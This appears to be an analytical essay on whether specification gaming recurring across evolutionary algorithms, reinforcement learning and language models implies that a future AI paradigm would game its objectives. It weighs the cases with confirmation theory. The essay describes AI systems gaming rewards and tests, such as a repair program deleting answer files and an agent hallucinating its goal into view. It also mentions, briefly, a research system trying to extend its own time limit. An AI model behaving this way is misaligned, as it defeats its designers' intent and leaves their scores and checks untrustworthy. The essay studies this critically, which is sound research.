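# Does specification gaming by different optimizers show that a future AI paradigm would game its objectives too?

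## What specification gaming is and what its recurrence is said to show

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on an objective as written but fails to do what the objective's designers intended. Examples in artificial intelligence go back at least to the early 1990s and include programs that breed virtual animals, game-playing agents and the language models behind today's chatbots. When the objective is a reward, a number that a learning system receives in return for its actions, researchers usually call the behaviour reward hacking. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list first posted in 2018, defines the term to include clear hacks but not solutions that are merely poor. *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) makes a similar distinction, using the example of a chess program that loses to mediocre opponents. The program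 pursues the right objective, winning, but lacks the skill to achieve it.

These cases may bear on AI that does not exist yet. Almost all of today's leading systems use deep learning, which stores what a system has learned in the connection strengths of a many-layered neural network, but future systems might not. A *successor paradigm* is any way of building transformative AI without deep learning, where transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. If optimization itself causes gaming, AI from a successor paradigm would be prone to it too. The past cases are a much poorer guide to how such AI would behave if the cause is something narrower.

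An *optimizer* is a procedure that searches for high-scoring solutions. The score is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable objective that stands in for what the designers want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, explains why designers can seldom avoid using a proxy. The aim of the dungeon game NetHack is to fetch an amulet from the lowest level and carry it back to the surface. Programs do this so rarely that a learner rewarded only for success would have nothing to learn from, so designers tend to reward the game's running score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters repeatedly.

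In that case the proxy itself rewarded the wrong thing. In other cases the proxy is sound, but a bug or missing rule in the test environment lets an agent skip the work. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two fuzzy, and it has to be, since designers can often close the same loophole by changing either the reward or the environment.

### How three kinds of optimizer choose solutions

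Evolutionary search scores a population of candidate solutions with a fitness function, discards the low scorers and replaces them with altered copies and combinations of the survivors. After enough rounds, the population consists of whatever the fitness function favours. In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims used this method to evolve the bodies and control circuits of virtual creatures. To evolve walking, he used horizontal speed as the measure of fitness. Some creatures scored well by growing tall and rigid and falling over, which moved their centre of mass sideways at high speed. Sims fixed this by letting every creature collapse first, with friction and muscle forces switched off, and measuring speed only once its centre of mass had stopped sinking. The description of the creatures as tall and rigid comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection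 of 32 anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018). Sims's web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, mentions a reel of outtakes with "unexpected methods of cheating".

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Designers write the reward, and the agent learns its behaviour by trial and error. The best-known case of gaming appears in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress towards the finish. It settled in a lagoon, where it circled and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20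 percent more than human players. Dung observes that this took skill, since a weaker agent might have missed the loop and simply raced. Dharna and colleagues think the layout of the course also mattered, and that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed a little differently or there had been no lagoon.

Training a large language model takes several stages, each with its own proxy. The model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts the model's internal weights to make these predictions more accurate. Human raters then rank alternative answers. Developers commonly use the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers. Further reinforcement learning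 improves particular skills, such as mathematics and coding.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells a case that OpenAI explained in April 2026. The company had built a reward model to give its AI a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the language models in training mentioned them more. Developers then used some of this output to train newer models, and the habit spread. This hack is mild, closer to a tic than to cheating, but the gap between the proxy OpenAI used and the personality it wanted is unusually easy to see.

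A trained model can also game an instruction it receives in use, when its weights are no longer changing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats this separately from reward hacking during training, but allows that the behaviour may often come from training. Some systems combine optimizers. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to programs and an evolutionary loop keeps the versions that score well. One user, quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), reported that the system had created a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant.

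### The exploit that turned up twice

The falling creatures have a later counterpart in reinforcement learning, and together they have become the standard example of two optimizers finding the same exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018; journal version 2019), Ha let a learning algorithm adjust a simulated walker's body along with the policy that moved it. The method worked well when Ha kept each body dimension within 75 percent of its original value. On an obstacle course, walkers with adjustable bodies solved the task in under 1,400 rounds of training, compared with nearly 4,600 for walkers with the standard body.

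Ha warned that the same method might produce unrealistic designs without the limits, and put examples under the heading "Bloopers" on the project's website. Dharna and colleagues describe these examples as "closely related morphological exploits", meaning exploits of body shape. The published experiments all kept the limits in place, so the evidence for the second half of the pair is a few demonstrations, with no count of how often runs without the limits went wrong.

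The two optimizers are also closer relatives than their names suggest. Ha's algorithm draws 192 candidates at a time from a bell-shaped distribution. Each candidate is a full set of numbers that fixes both body and policy, and its reward is an average over 16 attempts at the task. The algorithm then shifts the distribution towards the candidates that did well. For one parameter, say the length of a leg, with mean μ and spread σ, the estimated direction in which to move the mean is

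$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(w^i)\,\frac{w^i-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

where N is the number of candidates, wⁱ is candidate i's leg length and R(wⁱ) its reward. A candidate with longer legs than average and a high reward pulls the mean up. This is reinforcement learning by derivation, but Ha notes its connection to evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms, and a reader who saw only the procedure could easily take it for one. Both experiments, moreover, let the search change the body, scored it for getting along the ground and ran it in a physics simulator. What the pair shows is that the exploit survived a change from breeding free-form bodies in three dimensions to tuning a fixed body plan in two. That is a real change of method, though a fairly small one.

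Dharna and colleagues give another pair of examples. An evolutionary algorithm produced a six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and moved without using its feet, and a simulated humanoid later learned to slide forward on its hips with its feet almost never touching the ground. The humanoid's training method was again a hybrid, because it drew on novelty search, which rewards a system for doing things it has not done before. Its designers had also removed the rule that ends a run when the torso drops, to see what would happen. The outcome surprised them, but it is a weaker example of gaming than the boat in the lagoon because they had chosen to remove a safeguard.

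### From recurrence to a claim about optimization

Dharna and colleagues conclude from these pairs that recurrence "shows that reward hacking is not specific to a particular optimization algorithm". Read literally, this is a modest claim, and the evidence supports it. The paired methods overlap, but genetic algorithms still differ a good deal from the reinforcement learning behind the CoastRunners boat. Elsewhere in the paper they make the stronger claim that such failures "can occur in any objective-maximizing system", citing an image-translation system that turned aerial photographs into maps and back again. The system learned to hide a nearly invisible copy of the photograph in the map, which let it restore details that a map would not normally show. This case is useful to them because the system did not use reinforcement learning. But it did use deep learning, and one more case cannot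 establish that such failures can occur in any objective-maximizing system.

Dung argues from the concept of misalignment, which is broader than specification gaming and covers any system that pursues goals other than those its designers want. He writes that "there is every reason to think that misalignment is not limited to deep learning," but concedes in the same sentence that he has presented no case outside deep learning. His examples are the CoastRunners agent and two language models, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Earlier in the paper, he leaves it to future research to determine how far his claims extend beyond deep learning.

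Dung is confident because he takes misalignment to be a very general property, a mismatch between what designers intend and what a system aims at. In principle, the mismatch can arise in any system that has goals, and on Dung's undemanding criterion, a system has goals if ascribing them helps to predict or understand what it does. A chess program with no neural network would qualify. This seems right as an argument about what is possible. Dung also holds that some misalignment is the default outcome of building AI, at least with machine learning. The concept of misalignment alone could not support that claim, and Dung relies here on the experience of developers, who commonly get reward functions wrong at first and need many rounds of correction.

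A forecast about a successor paradigm needs a stronger claim than either statement. This claim, which may be called the universality hypothesis, is that strong optimization of an imperfect proxy leads to gaming, whatever the optimizer. The main observation people could cite for it is that gaming has recurred across different optimizers.

### Could, probably would, and often

Discussions of specification gaming tend to conflate three conclusions about AI from a future paradigm: that it could game its objectives, that it probably would, and that it would do so often or harmfully. These conclusions require different kinds of evidence.

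One clear case of gaming without deep learning is enough to show that a successor to deep learning could also game its objectives, and a tenth case would add almost nothing. Sims's creatures provide such a case, which Dung's paper lacks. A genetic algorithm bred them without deep learning, and their control circuits were small graphs of simple functions such as sums, sine waves and oscillators. Another case, also among the anecdotes of Dharna and colleagues, is a circuit from 2002 that an evolutionary algorithm assembled on real hardware. The experimenters wanted an oscillator, but the algorithm produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers and used them as its output. To doubt that a successor could game, one would have to point to some feature of its design, such as the absence of any proxy to game.

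To say that a successor would probably game its objectives, we need to know how common gaming is among comparable systems, and we can't get that from a list of cases. Dharna and colleagues chose their anecdotes because the behaviour was surprising, so people had little reason to submit cases where an optimizer did what its designers intended. A useful count would cover optimizers that people ran hard against flawed proxies, including the uneventful runs, and report what share ended in gaming. Applying that share to the successor would also require an argument that it belongs in the same group, which depends on how its builders set objectives and how hard they search.

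Judging whether gaming would be frequent or harmful requires knowing how often it happens, how severe it is and how much remains after designers make repairs. Sims fixed the falling by changing the test procedure, and Ha's limits on body size kept the walkers realistic. After describing the boat, OpenAI says of imperfect proxies in general that "often this works well". Some evidence on rates exists for current language models. Rogero reports an audit by the coding company Cursor that looked at 731 attempts at programming problems and estimated how many of the successes came from retrieving a known answer. Severity also varies widely. The boat harmed nobody, but a reinforcement-learning controller running the magnets of an experimental fusion reactor held the plasma steady with coils built for another purpose, which caused so much mechanical strain that the physicists asked the team not to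 do it again.

### Degrees of belief and the likelihood ratio

Nobody has built a successor yet, so no one can estimate the probability of any of these conclusions from repeated trials. Probability here has to mean degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how confident a reasonable person is, given what that person knows. Odds make it easier to work out how evidence should change that number. The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3.

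The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds. Suppose someone gives the universality hypothesis a probability of 25 percent, and then an unfamiliar optimizer finds a known loophole in its task. Suppose the chance of this was 80 percent if the hypothesis is true and 40 percent if it is false, since many optimizers might find a loophole even if not all would. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 40, or 2. Odds of 1 to 3 become 2 to 3, and the probability of the hypothesis rises from 25 to 40 percent. If the chance had been 80 percent either way, the ratio would have been 1, and the exploit, however striking, would not have changed the probability of the hypothesis.

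These figures are invented, but they show how one case can be strong evidence for one conclusion and weak evidence for another. If only deep learning produced gaming, Sims's falling creatures would have had almost no chance of appearing, so the likelihood ratio against that idea is enormous. The same creatures are only weak evidence against the idea that optimizers rarely game, because researchers have run evolutionary algorithms for decades, and even a rare fault would have produced a few memorable examples by now.

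## Why varied evidence can confirm more than repeated evidence

The argument from recurrence depends more on the variety of examples than on their number. A handful of examples spread over evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and language models seems to reveal more about other optimizers than a thousand examples of language models gaming their tests, which would reveal little. The best-known early advocate of this idea was William Whewell, a nineteenth-century English polymath.

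Whewell's *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History* (second edition, 1847) distinguishes two ways new facts can support a hypothesis. The new facts may be of the same kind as those the hypothesis was meant to explain. For example, the ancient theory that planets move on circles carried by other circles predicted eclipses correctly, even though it was wrong about how the heavens are arranged. Or the hypothesis may explain, without adjustment, facts of a quite different kind. Whewell called this the *consilience of inductions* and thought it much stronger evidence. Astronomers had inferred universal gravitation from how the sun, moon and planets disturb one another's motions. The same force then explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow turning of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated.

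Thomas Young's measurements of light show how consilience differs from mere agreement. Young calculated the wavelength of light from the fringes at the edges of shadows and got nearly the same figure as he had from the colours of thin films. If he had measured the fringes twice, the two results would probably have agreed too, but any mistake in his understanding of fringes would have affected both. The agreement between fringes and films is much harder to explain unless light is a wave of about that length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* describes the result of consilience as causal unification, the discovery that apparently separate classes of events share a cause.

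Gaming under several optimizers partly fits this pattern. Someone who explained Sims's falling creatures by the gap between what they were selected for, speed, and what was wanted, walking, could have explained OpenAI's circling boat without changing the theory. But the universality hypothesis predicts only that some gaming will occur. It doesn't predict a quantity, like Young's wavelength, that could be measured in both cases and found to agree. Much of the dispute is also about whether the creatures and the boat belong to different classes of facts at all.

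Whewell knew of no case in which consilience had supported a hypothesis that later proved false. Modern philosophers have formulated a more general and more cautious version of his idea, the *variety-of-evidence thesis*: other things equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, that is, raises its probability more. The condition "other things equal" is needed because two good measurements from one laboratory may well be stronger evidence than two bad ones from different laboratories. Philosophers could still call the thesis a truism in the 1990s, but several then tried to derive it from the rules of probability and found that it sometimes fails.

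### When asking the same source again is better

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models the first of these failures. A scientist tests a hypothesis with an instrument that gives a yes or a no. The instrument is reliable with probability r, and a reliable instrument is always correct. An unreliable one gives a yes with probability a, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The scientist does not know whether the instrument is reliable. Would two yeses be better evidence if they came from two separate instruments of this kind, or from one instrument used twice?

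Take a single yes first. If the hypothesis is true, the yes can come about in two ways: the instrument is reliable, or it is unreliable and guesses yes. These have a combined probability of r + (1−r)a. If the hypothesis is false, only a guess can produce a yes, with probability (1−r)a. The likelihood ratio of one yes is the first of these divided by the second. A second instrument is a fresh draw, so its yes multiplies the ratio by the same amount again:

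$$L_{\text{two instruments}}=\left(\frac{r+(1-r)a}{(1-r)a}\right)^{2}$$

With one instrument used twice, there is only one draw. Either it is reliable and correct both times, or it is unreliable and has to guess yes twice:

$$L_{\text{one instrument}}=\frac{r+(1-r)a^{2}}{(1-r)a^{2}}$$

The table gives the results for two settings of r and a.

| Likelihood ratio | r = a = 0.5 | r = a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
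| First yes | 3 | 2.25 |
| Second yes, from a new instrument | 3 | 2.25 |
| Second yes, from the same instrument | 1.67 | 3.22 |
| Both yeses, two instruments | 9 | 5.06 |
| Both yeses, one instrument | 5 | 7.25 |

When r and a are both 0.5, variety wins comfortably. When both are 0.2, it loses.

In the second setting, two yeses from the same instrument confirm the hypothesis more than one yes from each of two instruments, because repetition gives stronger evidence that the instrument is reliable. An unreliable instrument returns yes at random only a fifth of the time, so it seldom does so twice in a row. Suppose the hypothesis starts at 50 percent. The probability that the instrument is reliable then rises from 20 percent to 38 percent after the first yes and 76 percent after the second. A reliable instrument is never wrong, so this makes the hypothesis more probable too. If the two yeses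 come from separate instruments, each instrument is only 46 percent likely to be reliable. In the first setting, an unreliable instrument returns two yeses in a row a quarter of the time, so repetition is weaker evidence of reliability.

Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, restates that varied evidence confirms less than repeated evidence exactly when (1−a)(1−r) is greater than one half. In that case, an instrument is more likely than not to be a guesser that would guess no. This can't happen if the instrument is at least as likely to be reliable as unreliable. So varied evidence does worse only when the instruments are poor and their false alarms are rare.

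### Stuck instruments, and sources that are partly independent

A broken gauge usually sticks and gives the same wrong answer on every reading, rather than guessing. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (Claveau, 2013) rebuilds the model on this assumption. An unreliable instrument now always gives a yes or always gives a no, and a is the probability that it is stuck on yes. A second reading from the same instrument always matches the first, so it adds nothing. With r and a both at 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 2.25 for either one yes or two yeses from the same instrument, and 5.06 for a yes from each of two instruments. In this version, varied evidence confirms more than repeated evidence for every setting of r and a.

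Claveau then made a second change, and the problem returned. Real sources are often only partly independent. For example, one research team may use two kinds of apparatus but carry the same mistaken assumption into both experiments. Claveau therefore put sources on a scale from fully shared reliability to full independence. Full independence always confirms more than full sharing, but confirmation can dip in between. Suppose each instrument has a 5 percent chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, an 80 percent chance of being stuck on yes. Two yes readings have a likelihood ratio of 1.07 when reliability is fully shared, 1.06 a tenth of the way along the scale and 1.14 at full independence. Dips occur in the model only when the sources are at least 82 percent likely to be unreliable, and in this example the dip is small and the evidence is weak.

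Landes thinks the dips in Claveau's model come from the scale it uses to move from sharing to independence. Claveau raises certain probabilities to an increasing power and calculates the others so that everything adds up, and for some settings those others come out negative. With instruments that are 2.5 percent likely to be reliable and 90 percent likely to be stuck on yes if they are not, the probability that one is reliable while the other is stuck on yes is −0.03 percent at one point on the scale. Landes instead moves each probability in a straight line from its value under full sharing to its value under full independence, and the dips disappear. Some of the dips, including the one in the 5 percent example, never involved a negative probability, and Landes attributes those to the peculiar shape of Claveau's path. That objection is less decisive than a contradiction, but an effect that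 depends on the choice of scale is poor grounds for giving up the thesis. The straight line does not remove the original failure with guessing instruments.

Scientists usually test a hypothesis through its consequences, and a more serious failure can arise when two reports are about different consequences rather than the same one. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau and Grenier, 2019) keeps the stuck instruments and adds consequences that are only loosely tied to the hypothesis. In one example, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 percent, and the instrument is 75 percent likely to be reliable. The consequence occurs a third of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1 percent of the time if it is false. A first yes from the instrument raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79 percent. A second yes from the same instrument leaves it at 79 percent if it is about the same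 consequence, but lowers it to 67 percent if it is about a different one.

This happens because these consequences are uncommon even when the hypothesis is true. One positive report supports the hypothesis, but two in a row start to suggest that the instrument gives a positive report whatever it tests. The probability of that rises from 8 percent to 39 percent after the first report and 67 percent after the second. Restricting the thesis to decent sources doesn't rescue it, because the instrument in this example was a good one. Landes's objection doesn't apply either, because the example compares testing the same consequence again with testing a wholly different one, and so doesn't need a scale for degrees of variety in between.

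Claveau and Grenier found that testing a second consequence is the worse choice in 28 percent of the combinations they allowed when the tests share an instrument, and in 18 percent when the instruments are independent. They warn against reading these percentages as probabilities, since nobody knows how often each combination occurs in practice. They conclude that the thesis is a usable rule of thumb with many exceptions.

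Osimani and Landes (2023) varied the model again in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, letting reliable instruments make mistakes and unreliable ones lean towards yes instead of giving a fixed answer. The thesis failed there too. But Landes's formula for this model implies that the thesis fails only when a yes from the biased instrument would be better evidence than a yes from the reliable one, and that kind of bias must be rare.

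The stuck instrument is the more useful comparison for specification gaming. Collections of surprising anecdotes would fill up with gaming even if it were rare, so adding entries can't build trust the way repeated yeses do in Bovens and Hartmann's model. Claveau and Grenier's example also suggests some care is needed with varied evidence. If cases from many different optimizers were all selected in the same way, their number may reflect the selection more than the optimizers' behavior.

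### Variety as the elimination of rivals

All these models treat variety as some form of independence. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), argues that much of the varied evidence scientists rely on is not independent in any of the usual senses, and proposes a different account. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He ruled out currents and evaporation, then wondered whether the motion was peculiar to his plant, whose grains are unusually large and cylindrical. Pollen from other plants moved too, which left the possibility of a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter. Brown then tried powdered minerals, and they also moved. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century Jean Perrin could argue, in line with Einstein's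 theory, that the cause had to be the movement of the liquid's molecules.

By the standard of independence, Brown's experiments were barely varied. They had nearly everything in common, including the microscope and the water, so if something about the water had misled him with one pollen, it would have misled him with the next. Schupbach thinks they were valuable because each one could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. New evidence adds useful variety when the favoured hypothesis makes it very likely and some remaining rival makes it very unlikely. Variety therefore depends on which explanations are under consideration, and two experiments that look quite different may still fail to separate the rivals that matter.

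Schupbach also works out how much a successful test of this sort is worth. Suppose that, on the evidence so far, the favoured hypothesis has probability h and all explanations other than it and the rival under test have a combined probability c. Suppose too that these other explanations give the new result a probability k. If the result comes in and excludes the rival, his equations reduce to

$$\text{new probability of the favoured hypothesis}\approx\frac{h}{h+kc}$$

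Suppose the favoured hypothesis has a probability of 25 percent, the rival 50 percent and all other explanations together 25 percent. Suppose also that the other explanations make the result as probable as the favoured hypothesis does, so that k is 1. A result that rules out the rival then raises the favoured hypothesis to 50 percent. If the rival had started at only 5 percent and the other explanations at 70, the favoured hypothesis would have risen only from 25 percent to about 26. Ruling out an explanation therefore helps more if it was plausible and fitted the earlier evidence. But when k is 1, the other explanations gain in the same proportion as the favoured hypothesis, so its probability relative to theirs doesn't change.

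This account also helps explain why the models disagree. Two rival explanations of a first yes are that the instrument is guessing and that it is stuck on yes. If guessers seldom give a yes, a second yes from the same instrument is good evidence against guessing, but it is no evidence against the instrument being stuck. Using a new instrument addresses that possibility. Whether repetition or variety is better therefore depends on which explanation is the greater concern.

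### Four explanations of the gaming record

At least four explanations of the recorded cases of gaming deserve to be taken seriously.

- **Optimization of imperfect proxies.** Strong search finds whatever scores well, including the things that the designers forgot to rule out. This is the universality hypothesis.
- **Features of neural networks.** Something about how networks learn, or how gradient descent adjusts them, makes them prone to exploits that other systems would avoid.
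- **Designers' habits.** The people who build these systems share training, tools and customs, and they keep writing objectives with the same sorts of holes.
- **Selective reporting.** Gaming is uncommon, but people write up the funny and alarming cases and forget the runs in which nothing odd happened.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same case. Sims's measure of fitness was imperfect, the search exploited it, and the story has lasted partly because it is amusing. Schupbach's account still applies here, because it covers explanations that could both be true, as long as accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain. To keep the arithmetic simple, though, we can ask which of the four is the *main* explanation, the one without which most of the record would not exist.

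Suppose each explanation starts at 25 percent, and someone who knows only of neural networks that game their objectives then hears of an evolutionary algorithm gaming its objective without a neural network. One example is the evolved circuit that became a radio receiver, which consisted of electronic hardware. If neural networks were the main explanation, the chance of such a report should be very low, say 2 percent. Under each of the other explanations it might be 80 percent, because people wrote the fitness functions for evolutionary algorithms much as they write rewards, and someone collecting anecdotes would be likely to include a radio that nobody asked for.

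| Main explanation | Probability of the report | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization of imperfect proxies | 80% | 25% | 33% |
| Features of neural networks | 2% | 25% | 1% |
| Designers' habits | 80% | 25% | 33% |
| Selective reporting | 80% | 25% | 33% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them much. Evolutionary cases nearly rule out neural networks as the main explanation, which makes the universality hypothesis more probable, but it makes designers' habits and selective reporting more probable by just as much. A second evolutionary case would leave the universality hypothesis at about 33 percent, and so would a hundredth, because the neural network explanation already has almost no probability left to lose and the other two explanations predict every new case as well as universality does.

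Even the result about neural networks holds only for a strict version of that explanation. In a milder version, neural networks game often and other optimizers occasionally. A report of an evolutionary case might then have a probability of 40 percent. If so, the probability of the neural-network explanation would fall only to 14 percent, and that of the universality hypothesis would rise only to 29 percent. Testing the milder version would require comparing how often different optimizers game under similar objectives.

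The learning systems, including the CoastRunners boat and the language models, make it very unlikely that breeding, with its random mutations and large populations, is to blame for specification gaming. We might suspect that it was if we had only Sims's creatures and similar cases. Adding language models to the boat is less informative than it seems, because language models and most modern game-playing agents use neural networks, so neither group could provide evidence against an explanation based on neural networks. Similarly, Sims's creatures and Ha's walkers together are not evidence against an explanation based on designers' habits, since both men rewarded a body for covering ground.

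The recorded cases vary mostly in the type of optimizer. Evidence that designers' habits don't explain the gaming would have to come from objectives written by people with different training and tools, or from objectives that nobody in AI wrote. To counter the explanation that the cases were selectively reported, researchers would need to commit to publishing a set of runs in full before seeing the results. One such set could support the universality hypothesis more than another fifty anecdotes, even if every run used the same familiar optimizer.

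Eliminating rival explanations does less for a forecast than for a hypothesis that explains past results. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts Schupbach's account of Brownian motion but doubts that it carries over to most cases in which scientists compare simulations. Perrin's hypothesis about molecules explained the movements that people had seen. When several models of an epidemic agree that a treatment will work, the fact that it works in the world explains their agreement only if we add that the models are good guides to the world. The universality hypothesis is like Perrin's, since it would explain why the boat circled and the creatures fell. The claim that a successor to deep learning would game its objectives explains neither, so eliminating rivals can support it only through the universality hypothesis, and only as far as the successor is the kind of system to which that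 hypothesis applies.

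## What the cases share: people, test environments and ways of writing rewards

The evolutionary, reinforcement-learning and language-model cases share much more than strong search and a flawed proxy, so there may be a way to explain their resemblance without the universality hypothesis. A *common cause* is a factor that produced several of the cases, which means they are not independent evidence. The obvious candidates are the people involved, the software in which the optimizers ran, and the ways designers wrote objectives.

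### The compilers

Most of the well-known cases reach readers through three collections. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic organised *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* by writing to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions, picked 32 anecdotes and made the contributors co-authors. In the same year, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind began a master list of specification gaming, to which anyone can submit examples through an online form. A later copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. Fourteen are credited to the evolution collection, and another ten are credited at least partly to the writer Gwern Branwen, who kept his own list.

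Lehman, Krakovna and Clune also wrote the newest collection, with Dharna and two others. Sixteen of its 26 anecdotes are new first-hand accounts from the researchers involved, and the other ten come from interviews, blog posts and papers. Five of the six co-authors signed a call for stories, which the team posted on social media and sent to their professional networks. They also approached some people directly, including some who had already told them a suitable story "over drinks at a conference". They wanted stories about any behaviour that had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and their first example was hacking a reward function.

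Fifteen of the 26 anecdotes clearly fit the definition of specification gaming. Four more are arguable, including the fusion controller that strained its reactor and an automated research system that tried to extend its own time limit. The other seven describe other things, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. These proportions don't show how common gaming is, because the anecdotes came from a call for examples of it. In the 2018 collection, only eleven of the 27 stories with their own headings concern badly chosen fitness functions or exploited bugs. The rest are mostly about ingenious solutions and parallels with biology.

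People who compile examples of specification gaming influence which cases others hear about, and sometimes how those cases are described, but not what happened in the experiments. Sims's creatures, for example, fell over in 1994, and people collecting anecdotes in 2018 could not have caused that. But choosing similar stories from different fields can make the fields look more alike than they are, because people who look for gaming in every field will find some in each, whether it is common or rare there.

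### The experimenters

It matters more when the same people ran the experiments, because experimenters choose the task, the reward and the safeguards. Five of the 15 clear cases in the 2026 collection came from OpenAI. The first is the CoastRunners boat. In the second, a group of hide-and-seek players exploited their simulator, and in the third, a Minecraft player got credit for tools it had not made. In the fourth, a robot claw moved between the camera and an object, so human judges thought it had grasped the object. In the fifth, a language model steered every story towards a wedding party, because a reward model for cheerful text scored weddings highly. Paul Christiano worked on both the claw and the wedding parties, so his work links reinforcement learning and language models.

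Three more cases come from projects with Mikayel Samvelyan as lead author. Two used the video game StarCraft II, and the third was a search for prompts that make language models give unsafe answers. The other seven clear cases each come from a separate project.

Krakovna's list is similar, with 17 of its 62 entries coming from only seven projects, including three from Sims's creatures. Some contributors are also among the researchers who did most to popularise the term. Three of the nine people who wrote the blog post *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) supplied seven of the entries between them.

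The most damaging overlap is in one of the pairs that Dharna and colleagues offer as evidence of recurrence, the six-legged robot that moved without using its feet and the humanoid that slid along on its hips. The robot came from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that Clune helped invent. MAP-Elites divides possible solutions into a grid of different kinds and looks for the best one in each cell. The robot's designers defined the cells by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, so in one cell the algorithm had to find a fast walk with no foot contact at all. The designers assumed this was impossible, but the algorithm found a robot that walked on its elbows.

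The humanoid's designers also sorted gaits by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, and their method drew on novelty search, which Lehman helped invent. Both searches were set up to find movement without feet, so it is not very surprising that they did. The 2018 collection lists the robot under unexpected but valid solutions rather than misspecified fitness functions. The pair therefore adds very little evidence that specification gaming recurs across optimizers.

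Sims and Ha, who worked 24 years apart, have no such connection, but Ha's work does link two of the fields. In another experiment, he and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller for the game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the imitation monsters from firing, which would not have worked in the real game. The training method, CMA-ES, is an evolutionary algorithm, although the case looks like reinforcement learning.

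### The simulators and games

Researchers in different fields often use the same test environments so that they can compare their methods. Eleven of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* involve Atari games, and most of those come from deep reinforcement learning. The two from the game Q\*bert come from a University of Freiburg team that tried an evolutionary algorithm on the same benchmark, with the same scoring and the same bugs. In one, the player repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it, which earned points and, because of a bug, lost no life. In the other, the player finished the first level in a way that stopped the game from advancing, then collected points until time ran out, raising the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

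Physics simulators are a larger source of shared flaws. Four separate entries on the list exploit the way simulators handle contact. A simulator moves everything forward in small time steps. If one body overlaps another, or the floor, at the end of a step, the simulator pushes them apart, and the push can wrongly add energy. Some of Sims's creatures knocked two of their own corners together and shot into the air. In 2013 Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, sank into the floor between steps and moved along on the resulting vibrations. Code Bullet, a programmer who makes videos, reported in 2019 that his evolved creatures slid along by pushing one leg into the other. OpenAI's hide-and-seek players, which were trained by reinforcement learning, pushed ramps into a corner at an angle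 that forced them through the wall.

Counting perfect scores can also overstate the number of cheats in an experiment. GenProg is an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software. In one experiment, its fitness function compared each candidate's output with a correct answer stored in a file. One candidate deleted the answer files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score.

In the 2021 NetHack competition, some teams entered deep reinforcement-learning agents and others entered symbolic bots, which follow hand-written rules. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that the symbolic bots had three times the median score of the deep-learning ones, and that many teams pursued score "at the expense of progressing into the dungeon". A learning agent may discover by trial and error that killing weak monsters near the surface raises its score. A symbolic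 bot will stay near the surface only if its programmer writes rules that keep it there, so in some of these entries the optimizer was probably a person. If people and learning algorithms respond to a proxy in the same way, that supports the universality hypothesis. But this competition had only one proxy, the score, which the organisers had chosen for every team.

The choice was also reasonable. A typical human win scores several orders of magnitude higher than the best agents' median, so score and success go together among players good enough to win, but no entrant was anywhere near that good. The organisers suggested that future contests might credit particular achievements along the way.

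A second NetHack case shows that only one optimizer may find a loophole that is open to all of them. The task was to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with a reward based on a language model's judgement of what progress looks like, and it succeeded an unprecedented 40 percent of the time without ever leaving the first level. The agent ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, in which monsters keep changing their appearance, and eventually a monster beside it looked like the Oracle. This counted as success because the environment checked only appearances. Earlier algorithms had faced the same test without finding the trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs found it because it explored more thoroughly.

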